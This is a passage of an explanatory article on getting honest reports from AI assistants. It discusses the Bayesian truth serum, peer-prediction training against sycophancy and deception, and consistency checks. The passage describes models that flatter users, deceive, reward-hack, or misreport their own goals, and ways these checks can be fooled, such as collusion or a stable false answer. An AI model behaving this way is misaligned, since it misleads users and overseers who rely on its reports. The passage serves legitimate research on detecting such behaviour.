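The information score for "flattering" is ln(0.80 / 0.585) = 0.31. This answer is more common than predicted because reviewers who saw a frank comment underestimate how many others saw a flattering one.

The reviewers who said "frank" were honest but scored badly because they happened to read an unusual comment. They still couldn't have expected to score better by lying. A reviewer who has read a frank comment is 80 per cent sure that the assistant aims at accuracy, in which case "frank" would be the surprisingly common answer. The expected information score is 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62, or about +0.13, for saying "frank" and about −0.43 for saying "flattering". Prelec shows that honesty maximises the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority.

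*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method on people by asking which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

The serum has weaknesses that matter for machines. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, everyone scores 0, whether the answer is true or false. It also can't distinguish a group that always tells the truth from one that always says the opposite, since swapping the labels leaves the scores the same. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has a similar limit, because in its theory a consistent relabelling of the true answers scores as high as the truth.

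### Copies of one model as peers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train language models. They asked a small model a true-or-false question, added a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The truth serum scored the responses against one another, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward never used the correct answer.

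The user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. On the same questions, three of the four other models the researchers tried changed little. The researchers ran each experiment only once and can't explain why rewarding only the predictions worked almost as well as the full score.

Copies used as peers automatically share the same starting beliefs, as the theory requires, but they also share the same mistakes. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's beliefs were wrong, their reward "would preserve the error". If training has taught an assistant that its goal is accuracy when its goal is really approval, 64 samples of its answer will probably all be "accuracy", and the truth serum will score them all 0.

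Agreement between copies can also look like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten reviewers judge independently, and each is four times as likely to say "accuracy" when that is the assistant's goal as when it is not. If all ten say "accuracy", the evidence favours that goal by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. If the ten are copies that always give the same judgement, the evidence favours it by only 4 to 1.

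Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a form of peer prediction with a third model, called the expert. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing another's. If A is the answer that receives the score and B is the answer the expert is predicting, A's score is

*ln P(B | A) − ln P(B)*.

For example, if reading A raises the expert's probability of B from 0.5 to 0.68, A scores about 0.31. The idea is that informed, honest answers better predict what others will say.

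Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, far too few to judge the answers well itself. When the researchers asked language models to judge answers directly, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

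The four participants in the training experiment were copies of one model, and only one was instructed to deceive. An honest answer therefore helped predict the answers of honest peers. If all four had shared a false belief about their goal, the false answer would have best predicted the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied group can make up for differences in starting beliefs, but they leave collusion between participants as an open problem.

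Both studies tested their methods on questions with known answers, not on reports about goals. Models from different developers, each reading different records of the assistant's behaviour, might be better peers for reports about goals. But if the assistant had information about its goal that didn't appear in those records, the peers' reports couldn't confirm it, and peer prediction would give the assistant no incentive to reveal it.

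### Consistency as a score

Researchers can also compare an assistant's answers with one another. This can reveal errors even if nobody knows the truth. Suppose an assistant must aim at either accuracy or approval, and it gives accuracy a probability of 0.8 in one conversation and approval a probability of 0.7 in another. The two should add up to 1. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45, and this pair does better whichever goal the assistant has:

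| Reports for accuracy and approval | Total Brier score if the goal is accuracy | Total Brier score if the goal is approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

So researchers know that the original reports score at least 0.125 worse than they need to. But an assistant that reports 1 for accuracy and 0 for approval passes the same check, even if it flatters every user.

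Training for consistency can therefore produce a stable error. Mytsyk and colleagues saw this when they rewarded only the information score. The model ended up giving a single answer, so the user's opinion hardly ever changed its answer under the prompt used in training. Its sycophancy score improved, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models with planted faults. Most runs reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but only 25% of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. One method trains a model's internal activity to stay the same when a prompt contains a misleading cue. On average, it reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

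The sycophantic models had been trained on examples in which the model confirmed users' correct answers to maths problems. This training fit a goal of either accuracy or approval, and the models went on to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works in almost any conversation, so consistency training strengthens it. Reward hacking takes many forms that depend on the task, which makes it easier to disrupt.

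The increase in sycophancy came mostly from models without earlier training on human feedback. It averaged about 20 points in two Llama models without this training, and sycophancy barely changed in the versions that had it. The effect also depended on the kind of consistency training. Sycophancy rose by 8 points when models revised their own answers before learning from them, but stayed about the same when they learned from the answers unrevised.

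Pres and colleagues favour training for consistency, but acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend also rewarding the model for being helpful and specific. Researchers could also check what an assistant says about its goals against its choices, which would catch an assistant that always said it aimed at accuracy but flattered users.
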